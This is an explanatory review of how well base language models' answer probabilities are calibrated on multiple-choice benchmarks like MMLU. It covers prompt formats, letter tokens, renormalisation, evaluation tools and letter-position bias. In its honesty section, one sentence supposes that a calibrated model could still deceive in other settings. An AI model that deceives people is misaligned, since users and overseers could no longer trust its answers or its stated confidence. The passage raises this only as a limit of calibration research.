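# Calibration of base language models on multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks

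## Base models, multiple-choice benchmarks and the meaning of calibration

A language model predicts text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match actual outcomes. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Multiple-choice exams make this easy to check because every question has a short list of possible answers and an answer key. Much of the research uses base models, which have been through only the first and longest part of training, and two large collections of questions, MMLU and BIG-bench.

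### What a base model is

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every probability is positive, and together they add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" gets most of the probability, and the token for "banana" gets a tiny but nonzero amount.

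The scores come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) defines a base model as one that has had only this training. Pretraining can have several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recent open model family trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage, then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle.

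Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Chan and colleagues describe the usual method, which has two stages. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response counts towards the training signal. Developers then train the model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected, to widen the gap in probability between them. On one influential view, which Laubrock (2026) sets out in *Represented but misread*, post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. If that is right, the base model already has the knowledge that the assistant uses to answer exam questions.

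The two kinds of model are not sharply separated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that midtraining data often include text formatted as instructions and responses. Developers may therefore release a model as "base" after training it on a fair amount of question answering. Anyone comparing base models from two companies should find out what their midtraining data contained.

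A more basic worry about giving exams to base models is that pretraining rewards correct answers only insofar as they are probable text. Chan and colleagues imagine a textbook that prints a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model trained on such books may well continue the word "Answer:" with a wrong letter, which would be consistent with its training objective. They are criticizing research that draws conclusions about reasoning from base models. The objection seems weaker against calibration research, which compares a model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct and doesn't need to assume that the model is trying to be right. But it does suggest why a base model might be poorly calibrated. If the model assigns some probability to the text containing a deliberate mistake, it will give the correct letter less probability than it should.

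### Two collections of exam questions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The benchmark covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, and the rest are used for tuning and as solved examples placed before a question. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 90%.

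Every subject has at least 100 test questions. That is more than most exams for people have, but it is a small number for studying calibration, because sorting 100 answers into ten groups by confidence leaves an average of ten per group.

One of the high school mathematics questions asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Option A is 75, B is 76, C is 22 and D is 23. The answer is B, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose A. Suppose a base model reads this question, followed by "Answer:", and gives 30% to A, 60% to B, 6% to C and 4% to D (ignoring the small probability it gives to other tokens). The model's answer is then B, and its confidence, which is the probability of its top-ranked letter, is 60%.

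BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a miscellaneous collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Only some of the tasks are multiple-choice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used all the multiple-choice tasks in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic.

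The number of options differs from task to task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) note in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that, of the 23 difficult tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard subset, eight have two possible answers and another five have at most five. This matters for calibration because the top-ranked of two options always has at least half of their combined probability, whereas the top-ranked of four can have as little as a quarter. If all the tasks are put on one plot, the low-confidence answers come only from tasks with more options, so the left and right ends of the plot cover partly different tasks.

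*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that the compilers of the Hard subset dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. One would expect this selection to make the models of that time look overconfident on the remaining tasks, because it removed the ones they did well on. Kazemi and colleagues report that the best recent models now score above 90% on the subset, which leaves few errors for testing calibration. At 90%, a task of 250 questions yields 25 wrong answers.

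### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

The textbook case is easy to state. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right; the example is from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. Perfect calibration demands this at every level of confidence:

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

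where the upright bar means "given that". No real system gets there, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) concedes for neural networks in general, so in practice the talk is of being near to it or far from it.

A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the share of right answers, and underconfident where its confidence falls short of that share. The same model can be both. Here is an invented one that answers 300 questions at just three levels of confidence:

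| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | At this level the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 62 | underconfident |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | calibrated |
| 90% | 100 | 78 | overconfident |

The model's reliability curve plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. This model's first point lies above the diagonal, the second on it and the third below, so its curve is flatter than the diagonal. The averages don't show this, because mean confidence and overall accuracy (210 right answers out of 300) are both 70%. The curve can also mislead, because it does not show how many answers each point is based on. Zhu and colleagues warn that points based on very few answers may misrepresent the model. Some researchers plot the probability of every answer letter instead of just the top one, in which case the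 30% for option A in the counting question is also checked as a prediction.

Calibration is defined over a set of questions. A single answer is either right or wrong, so no probability strictly between 0 and 1 can match it. Over a whole set, a classifier can make many mistakes and still be well calibrated, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) states explicitly. Whether a model is calibrated depends on which questions are in the set. For example, a model could be overconfident in law and underconfident in history, yet appear well calibrated on the two combined.

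Calibration is also different from accuracy. A model that knows nothing and gives each of the four letters 25% on every MMLU question is perfectly calibrated, because one letter in four is correct, so exactly 25% of the letters given 25% are right. (If only the top answer counts, breaking the four-way tie at random gives 25% accuracy on average.) More generally, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequencies meets the definition of calibration just as well as the ideal predictor does.

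On a finite set of questions, such a predictor may even have a lower calibration error than an informative one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that, for predictions of yes-or-no events, always reporting the overall frequency gives a lower error on all known calibration measures than reporting honest, informative probabilities. The informative predictor spreads its answers over many confidence levels, and at each level chance alone moves the share of right answers away from the stated confidence. A low calibration error therefore gives very little information without an accuracy figure.

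The guesser has the same confidence in every answer, and so lacks what forecasters call sharpness, or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning. This person is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The paper also observes that calibration is harder to achieve with more informative predictions. For exam questions, a closely related idea is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is modest in the table above, where the share of right answers rises with confidence, but only from 62% to 78%.

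### The connection with honesty

Kadavath and colleagues count calibration as one part of honesty in AI systems, along with truthfulness, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. They reason that an honest system has to judge accurately how reliable its own knowledge is. If a model's probabilities track its errors, they provide usable information about what the model does not know.

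Calibrated probabilities can be used to decide which questions to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a blank scores zero. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering raises the expected score when p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, that is, when p is above 80%. With a calibrated model, one can therefore accept answers above 80% confidence, leave the rest blank, and on average get the score that the probabilities predict. Simeone derives this guarantee in general form. For the model in the table, the rule accepts the answers at 90% confidence, with a predicted gain of half a point each. But only 78% of those answers are right, so the model loses an average of a tenth of a point on each. The know-nothing guesser, at 25% confidence, would leave every question blank and score zero.

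Hendrycks and colleagues go further and write that nobody should trust a model's prediction unless the model is calibrated. That seems too strong. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are reliably right 78% of the time, a user who has measured this can treat 90% as 78%, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. But that is a big assumption, and most users haven't measured their model's calibration, so the advice is still reasonable in practice.

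Kadavath and colleagues point out limits to the link between calibration and honesty. Pretraining is a form of imitating people, and their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say. An answer key also records what people say rather than the truth wherever its compilers were mistaken. A model can also be calibrated on answer letters and still deceive in other settings.

Few members of the public use base models directly; they use post-trained ones. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, and in every pair the post-trained version was more accurate on MMLU but worse calibrated. This difference accounts for a good part of the interest in base models. If the base model's probabilities track its errors and the assistant's do not, then the information was there before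 post-training, and the miscalibration comes from what post-training did to the probabilities. Laubrock treats such a gap between what a model represents and what it answers as a central concern for judging whether language models are honest.

All of that depends on base models being calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a language model's probabilities over A, B, C and D are "often calibrated". This leaves open for which models, subjects and prompts the reliability curve lies near the diagonal, and whether it shows overconfidence or underconfidence where it does not.

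## Choosing the prompt and reading a probability for each answer letter

A base model only continues text, so an experimenter has to turn an exam question into a text that an answer letter would naturally continue. The usual method is to write out the question and its lettered options, end with "Answer:" and look at the probabilities for the next token. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how such prompts should end, uses this layout for base models, filled in here with the counting question from the previous section:

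```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers).
Question: How many numbers does the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contain?
A. 75
B. 76
C. 22
D. 23
Answer:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no solved examples. A five-shot prompt starts with five other questions in the same layout, each with the correct letter after "Answer:".

The experimenter runs the model once on the whole text, without generating any new text. This produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary at the position after the colon, and the experimenter selects the logits of the four answer letters. Suppose they are 14.3 for A, 15.0 for B, 12.7 for C and 12.3 for D. The softmax described earlier converts these to probabilities of 30%, 60%, 6% and 4%, the same as in the counting example, so the model's answer is B with 60% confidence.

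That is the whole procedure, but several details that look trivial can change the result.

### Which token stands for the letter

Many tokenizers have two tokens for each letter, one for the bare letter and one that includes a space before it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The natural token to read is the one with the space if the prompt ends with the colon, and the bare letter if the prompt ends with a space after the colon. Published papers differ in which of the two they use.

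*Mind the Gap* compares them on MMLU, using zero-shot prompts. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the models, both as percentages. ECE is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, and a later section explains how to compute it.

| Model | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space and letter | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
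| GPT Neo 2.7B | 12.00 | 4.05 | 23.65 | 24.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 | 56.25 | 57.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.88 | 3.05 | 69.38 | 70.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.16 | 1.15 | 37.25 | 38.88 |

The token with the space gives higher accuracy for all five models and a lower ECE for four of them. The likely reason is that a tokenizer turns the ordinary text "Answer: B" into a token for the colon and a token for " B", so a prompt that ends in a separate space produces a token sequence that is rare in training.

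A reasonable argument for the bare letter is that the options in the list usually begin with bare letters, so the answer would match the label exactly. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, gets the same match by putting a space before each label in the list. *Mind the Gap* tries this on Llama 3.1 8B, reading the token with the space, and reports an accuracy of 63.25% and an ECE of 0.74%, both slightly worse than without the extra spaces. The match does not seem to help, at least for this model.

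Larger changes to the layout matter more. Putting the options before the question cuts the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.93% to 48.02% and raises its ECE from 0.50% to 2.74%. Labelling the options 1 to 4 gives an ECE of 1.94%. These errors are still small, but the largest is more than five times the smallest, with the same model and questions.

### Letters or the full text of each option

Gu and colleagues contrast the lettered format with the "cloze" format, which researchers introduced when evaluating GPT-3. The cloze prompt contains the question but no list of options. The experimenter puts each option in turn after "Answer:", multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and takes the option with the highest product as the model's answer.

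The cloze format is closer to ordinary text, and small base models often need it because they cannot yet use lettered options. Stronger models do better with letters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B with 25 solved examples has a published accuracy of 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% in the lettered format.

For calibration, the cloze format has two serious problems. The first is that longer options tend to get lower probabilities. Suppose one option has two tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and another has six tokens, each with a probability of 75%. The products are 25% and about 18%, so the short option wins even though each token of the long one is more probable. To correct for length, evaluators often divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens or characters. Another correction, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), divides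 an option's probability by the probability it has after "Answer:" alone, without the question. Among 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested on MMLU, seven scored best with the character correction and eight with PMI.

These corrections help to rank the options, but the corrected scores are no longer probabilities that the model assigns to anything. In the example, scaling the two products to add up to 100% gives the short option 58% and the long one 42%. If the experimenter first corrects for the number of tokens, the scores become 50 and 75, and scaling gives 40% and 60%. The correction changes both the answer and the confidence, and the definition of calibration doesn't specify which version to test.

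The other problem with the cloze format is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president. Even a model that is certain of the answer has to divide its probability among the wordings, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the fact. This ambiguity mostly disappears when the prompt lists the options and the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with letters than with BIG-bench's default format, in a comparison described later. The cloze format also can't handle an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others.

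Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, moved further from the exam format by having a language model rewrite every option as a full statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris". They then checked which statement was most predictable per token for each of 95 base and post-trained models. This method's accuracy rose only slowly with model size, while accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice prompts rose steeply. In nearly all the models, the best and second-best statements were almost equally predictable. A confidence based on such small differences would be close to an even split whether or not the model had learned the answer. Bondielli and colleagues say they did not design the method to give calibrated probabilities, and their results are a good reason not to use it for that.

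### Raw and renormalised probability

In the counting example, the softmax covered only the four letters, but the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. After "Answer:", a base model might assign some of that probability to a line break, the word "The", or the text of an option.

Suppose that the probabilities over the whole vocabulary are 0.12 for A, 0.04 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.02 for D. The letters together have 0.20, and other tokens have the remaining 0.80. The raw confidence is 0.12. The renormalised letter probability of A is its share of the letters' total:

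0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.60

Dividing each letter's probability by the total for the four letters gives the same result as a softmax over their logits, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels out. If a model gives many answers with a raw confidence of 12% and a renormalised confidence of 60%, and 60% of them are right, the raw confidence is 48 percentage points too low. The renormalised confidence matches the accuracy, even though the model, prompt and answers are the same.

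Renormalising never changes which letter has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But it can change which answers look most confident, because the letters' total probability varies from question to question. Suppose the model gives the letters 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 on a second question. Its raw confidence is 0.30, above the 0.12 of the first question, but its renormalised confidence is about 0.32, below the first question's 0.60. Renormalising can therefore affect discrimination as well as calibration.

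In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Small 3.1, a base model with 24 billion parameters. Renormalising over the answer letters brought its reliability curves much closer to the diagonal on all their multiple-choice datasets. They had started from the hypothesis that raw probabilities might capture general uncertainty, because a model that doesn't understand a question might put its probability on other tokens. Renormalising discards that signal. But they found that the letters' total probability depended mainly on whether the model had picked up the answer format.

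The size of the effect is better known for post-trained models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that switching between raw and renormalised confidence changed ECE by an average of 14.9 percentage points in small instruction-tuned models. The change could well be larger for base models, which tend to leave more probability outside the valid answers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that the base model left more probability outside them than the chat model in nearly all the pairs it compares, although its tasks are not exam questions.

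The renormalised probability seems clearly better than the raw probability for testing whether a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The raw probability measures how likely the model is to write the answer letter next.

### Why base models look underconfident without examples

The most detailed study of this problem is by He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. They tested base models from the Llama and Llama 2 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks:

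- MMLU
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text
- OpenbookQA, on elementary science
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- LogiQA, on logical reasoning
- CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic
- IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative

They put all the tasks into the lettered format and ran each one zero-shot and five-shot. To see how much the solved examples mattered, they repeated the five-shot runs with three different sets of examples. MMLU comes with five standard examples, so there they used the same five in three different orders. When five examples were too long for the model's context, as with the film reviews, they used fewer.

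For answer labels, He and colleagues also compared two styles, "A" and "(A)". In the "A" style, the model's next token is the letter. In the "(A)" style, the prompt ends with "Answer: (", and they read the letter's probability after the parenthesis. In both styles, they took the highest-ranked letter as the answer and its raw probability over the whole vocabulary as the confidence.

With the "A" style and no examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU and had a high ECE. The four letters had a low total probability, so confidence in any one of them was also low. He et al. call this a format preference, meaning that the models tend not to start their answer with a letter. With five solved examples, the letters' total probability and the confidence both rose, and ECE fell sharply. Averaged over all tasks and both styles, the gap in ECE between zero-shot and five-shot prompts was especially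 large for the bigger models, and large models with examples were the best calibrated.

The "(A)" style made the gap between zero-shot and five-shot much smaller because the parenthesis in the prompt already settles the format. A base model could continue "Answer:" in many ways, but a letter is one of the few sensible continuations of "Answer: (". He et al. also measured how likely the models were to write the parenthesis themselves. This probability was low without examples and rose with them, as the letters' total probability did in the "A" style.

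The parenthesis may also help because "A" is an English word. After "Answer:", some of the probability of "A" comes from sentences such as "A list of this kind has...", which don't choose option A. Such sentences are much less likely after an opening parenthesis. The other letters have this problem to a lesser degree, so it may be one source of letter preference, which the next section covers.

The improvement in calibration depended on the task and on the examples in the prompt. ECE varied more between example sets on some tasks than on others, and it varied least for the large base models.

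### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

He and colleagues turn this explanation into a formula. They split the probability of a response into two factors:

P(response | prompt) = P(response | prompt, format) × P(format | prompt)

The first factor, answer uncertainty, is how the model divides its probability among the options, given that it answers with a letter. The second, format uncertainty, is how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all. In the worked example, the answer factor for A is 0.60 and the format factor is 0.20, and multiplying them gives the raw probability of 0.12. Renormalising leaves only the answer factor.

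Part of this follows from the rules of probability. The factors multiply exactly as long as every response belongs to one and only one format. He and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it holds well enough here, except in cases like the word "A".

The important assumption is that a base model's answer factor is well calibrated. He and colleagues base this on the pattern in their results and do not derive it. It is a plausible reading, since calibration is good when the examples push the format factor towards 1, but the same plots can't serve as independent evidence for it. The assumption fits some models better than others, and He and colleagues name Llama 2 70B as the most consistent with it across the seven tasks.

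They also assume that solved examples change the format factor and leave the answer factor nearly untouched. This can be only approximately true. Changing the format factor scales the probabilities of all the letters equally, so it can't affect which letter is most probable, or the accuracy. Yet in *Mind the Gap*, five examples raise the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 63.93% to 65.78%, so they must have changed some of the answers as well as the format.

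A training experiment by He et al. better supports treating the two factors as separate. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama model further on an artificial task of picking the option that matched a given word. In one version, the training loss included only the opening parenthesis. The model became more likely to write the parenthesis, while its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model with five examples in the prompt. In another version, the loss included only the letter, and the model became overconfident on MMLU. So at least one small model can be trained on the format without much effect on its answer probabilities.

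### How far renormalising alone removes the underconfidence

If the answer factor were perfectly calibrated without examples, renormalising would remove all of the zero-shot underconfidence. The nearest test in the study by He and colleagues is the "(A)" style, which reduced the gap between zero-shot and five-shot but did not eliminate it. This result is inconclusive because they still took confidence over the whole vocabulary, and tokens other than the answer letters may have had some of the probability even after the parenthesis.

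*Mind the Gap* gives a more direct answer, because it renormalises the letter probabilities throughout. Llama 2 7B, which belongs to one of the model families that He and colleagues studied, has a zero-shot ECE of 1.15% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.50% without examples and 0.37% with five, so renormalising leaves very little error for the examples to reduce. Of the eleven models in the study that are not labelled as instruction-tuned, nine have a zero-shot ECE below 2% on MMLU when the experimenter reads the probability of the letter token that includes the space.

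The label style matters little after renormalising, as the two-factor account predicts. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching from "A" to "(A)" raises ECE from 0.50% to 1.07%. The parenthesis improves raw probabilities by fixing the answer format, but renormalising already corrects for format.

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also gave base models a zero-shot prompt and renormalised the answer probabilities. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, they measured an ECE of 2.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1% for Qwen3 8B and 5.3% for Ministral 3 8B. These errors are larger, but still small compared with the 48-point gap that raw probabilities could produce in the worked example.

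On MMLU, renormalising alone seems to remove most of the zero-shot underconfidence. It is less reliable on other benchmarks. With renormalised letters, Llama 2 7B has a zero-shot ECE of 9.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 7.1% on TruthfulQA. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so these figures could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence. Either way, the errors come from the answer probabilities themselves, not from the format.

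Renormalising also can't help a model that does no better than guessing. GPT Neo 2.7B, an older model, scores 24.39% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. Its top letter always has at least 25% of the letters' total probability, which is more than its accuracy, so it is overconfident on average. Its ECE is 4.05%.

### Newer base models and low letter totals

One might expect recent base models to have outgrown the format problem, since their training data often include questions and answers. Müller and colleagues found that it persists. They tested recent models with four prompts, each containing three solved examples, and measured the average total probability of the letters:

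| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: instructions, headings, "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 2: plain text, "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 3: instructions, "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 4: instructions, answer between special tags | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The base models did best with the plainest prompt, and the instruction-tuned models did best with detailed instructions. Müller and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it had the highest average across all model types, although it suited the base models poorly. Comparing raw probabilities under this prompt would have been unfair to the base models, so the researchers restricted the next token to A, B, C or D, which has the same effect as renormalising the probabilities over those four letters.

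These totals are surprisingly low for prompts with three examples, given how well five examples worked for He and colleagues. One model may account for part of the difference. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, none of the letters appeared among the 20 most likely tokens on any of the 25,316 questions under any of the four prompts. If this model counted as zero in the averages, the other five base models would average 0.71 on the second prompt and 0.28 on the first. Such a complete failure looks more like a technical fault than a tendency to answer in another format, especially as *Mind the Gap* got well-calibrated answers from two smaller Gemma 3 models. But even an average of 0.71 leaves 0.29 of the probability outside the letters, so solved examples do not guarantee that a raw probability is usable.

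Much software returns only the most likely tokens (20 in the Gemma case). If an answer letter is missing from that list, the experimenter can't renormalise properly without getting its logit another way. When the letters' total probability is tiny, renormalising also magnifies small differences between tokens to which the model gave very low probability. Müller and colleagues warn that forcing a model into a format it has not understood can produce answers that look valid but mean little. A low total is therefore worth reporting even when the final curve uses renormalised probabilities.

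### What evaluation software computes by default

Many researchers use a package such as lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, instead of writing this procedure themselves. For a multiple-choice task, the package computes the log-probability of each answer choice given the prompt, according to its *Concepts & Architecture* page. The choices can be letters or full texts, depending on how the task's author set it up. The package puts a space between prompt and answer by default, as its *your first task* guide explains. With most tokenizers, it therefore scores the token that includes the space, which *Mind the Gap* recommends.

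lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics* page lists two default scores for multiple-choice tasks, accuracy and accuracy corrected for the length of each option, but neither measures calibration. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* post explains that the length correction divides by the number of bytes so that the result does not depend on the tokenizer.

lm-evaluation-harness can also compute a Brier score. It first applies a softmax to the log-probabilities of the choices, so that their probabilities sum to 1. The score is the squared difference between each option's probability and its correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), summed over the options. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it can't replace a reliability curve.

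Lighteval, a similar package from Hugging Face, also ranks the choices by log-probability. Hugging Face's *Metric List* recommends a length correction for Lighteval's accuracy score. *Mind the Gap* reports that Lighteval has treated the space before the answer differently across datasets. Lighteval may therefore read different tokens for the same letter on two benchmarks.

Some developers choose the format separately for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family, follows the OLMES standard by scoring every base model in both the lettered and the cloze format and keeping the better result. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy in both small and large models, but it would be a mistake for calibration, because one model's curve could show letter probabilities and another's the probabilities of whole phrases.

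Software can also take the answer and the confidence from different places. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their own code used one rule to decide whether the written answer was right and another to decide which letter the confidence belonged to. When they asked instruction-tuned models to reason before answering, the first rule often missed the answer, and measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Reading the answer and the confidence from the same set of letter probabilities avoids this problem.

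### What a report has to state

For someone else to be able to reproduce a reliability curve, a report needs to give at least the following:

- the exact model version, and whether it is a base model
- the dataset version, which part of it was used, and the number of questions
- the full text of the prompt, including any instructions and the last character before the answer
- the number of solved examples, where they come from, and their order
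- the label style, and the exact tokens whose probabilities count as the letters
- in the cloze format, the correction for length
- whether the probabilities are raw or renormalised, and the average total probability of the letters
- what happens when the software does not return a letter's probability
- whether the curve counts only the top answer or every option, and how it groups the answers into bins

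Two five-shot prompts can give the model different information, depending on how the solved examples are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test questions and, for MMLU, mixed the subjects, so a law question could follow examples from chemistry. Gu and colleagues use five hand-picked examples for each task, with the correct answers spread across the letters.

Publishing the raw log-probability of every letter for every question, along with the correct answer, would be even better. The files are small, and with them anyone could compute both kinds of confidence and redraw the curve without rerunning the model.

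## Letter preference and the order of the options

Renormalising removes the effect of probability that a base model puts on other tokens, but it doesn't correct a preference for one answer letter that is unconnected with the options. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) give a small example in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They showed GPT-3, a base model, a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it gave A the highest probability. It did the same when they put French beans first and pizza last.

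Letter preference is a model's tendency to favour a letter or position regardless of which option is there. It matters for calibration because a probability that depends partly on the letter is a poor estimate of how likely the option is to be right.

### From an option to its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to choose an option and then find the letter that goes with it. Robinson and colleagues call the second step symbol binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also describes multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation.

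To measure binding, Robinson and colleagues showed a model each question with its options in every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer, counted by the option's content and not its letter. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option is labeled A in a quarter of the orders. Choosing the same option in every order scores 100%, even if that option is wrong.

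On 100 science questions from OpenbookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as Codex, which was further trained on code, and the larger of two InstructGPT models, which was further trained on instructions. Weak binding also went with low accuracy in the lettered format. With five solved examples, GPT-3 got 41.4% of OpenbookQA right in that format and 57.4% in the best cloze format, while Codex got 83.0% and 65.6%. A base model of that generation could therefore have a bad reliability curve on letters because of weak binding, even where it knew the answers.

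### Separating letters from positions

In an ordinary prompt, A always comes first, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answers to each letter in turn and found that some models avoid D. It notes that this test can't distinguish avoiding the letter from avoiding the last place in the list.

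Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate letter preference from the effect of option order. They tested 20 models, including base models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Moving the right answers greatly changed the accuracy of some models. Llama 30B's zero-shot accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A, and 41.2% with every right answer at D.

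Zheng and colleagues then separated the effects of label and position in two ways. In one test they scrambled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. This averages out a preference for a position but not a preference for a letter. In the other test they removed the labels and had the model choose among the options' texts. They measured the preference by computing accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was at A, B, C and D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with normal labels, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 without labels. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the preference and that position had a weaker, less regular effect.

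The results for base models are less consistent. Removing the labels cut the spread from 17.4 to 2.6 points for Llama 13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B, and raised it from 4.1 to 4.9 for Llama 2 70B. For these models, the test also changes the scoring from letter probabilities to length-corrected probabilities of whole options, so some of the change in spread may be unrelated to the letters. The distinction between letter preference and position preference often doesn't matter in practice, because with the usual labels each letter always has the same position, and one correction can cover both.

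The preferred letter is hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of the same family. Llama 30B was biased against C in zero-shot prompts and towards C in five-shot prompts.

### Letter preference in newer models

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models, 13 of them base models, on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every cyclic shift of its options, so a four-option question was asked in four orders and each option appeared under each letter exactly once. A question "flips" if the model's chosen option changes between orders.

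When a question doesn't flip, the model chooses each letter once, so only flipping questions can make the overall choice of letters uneven. Ok and colleagues show that this unevenness equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by the unevenness among those questions. For example, a standard deviation of 0.04 in the letters' shares could come from 40% of questions flipping, with a standard deviation of 0.10 among them, or from 10% flipping, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

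More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Models also flipped more often on questions where the top two letters had similar probabilities, so letter preference probably distorts a reliability curve most at low and moderate confidence. The study's averages combine base and post-trained models, so they don't show which kind has the stronger preference.

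Scale seems to reduce position bias, at least after post-training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved every right answer on MMLU to each letter in turn. Zero-shot accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

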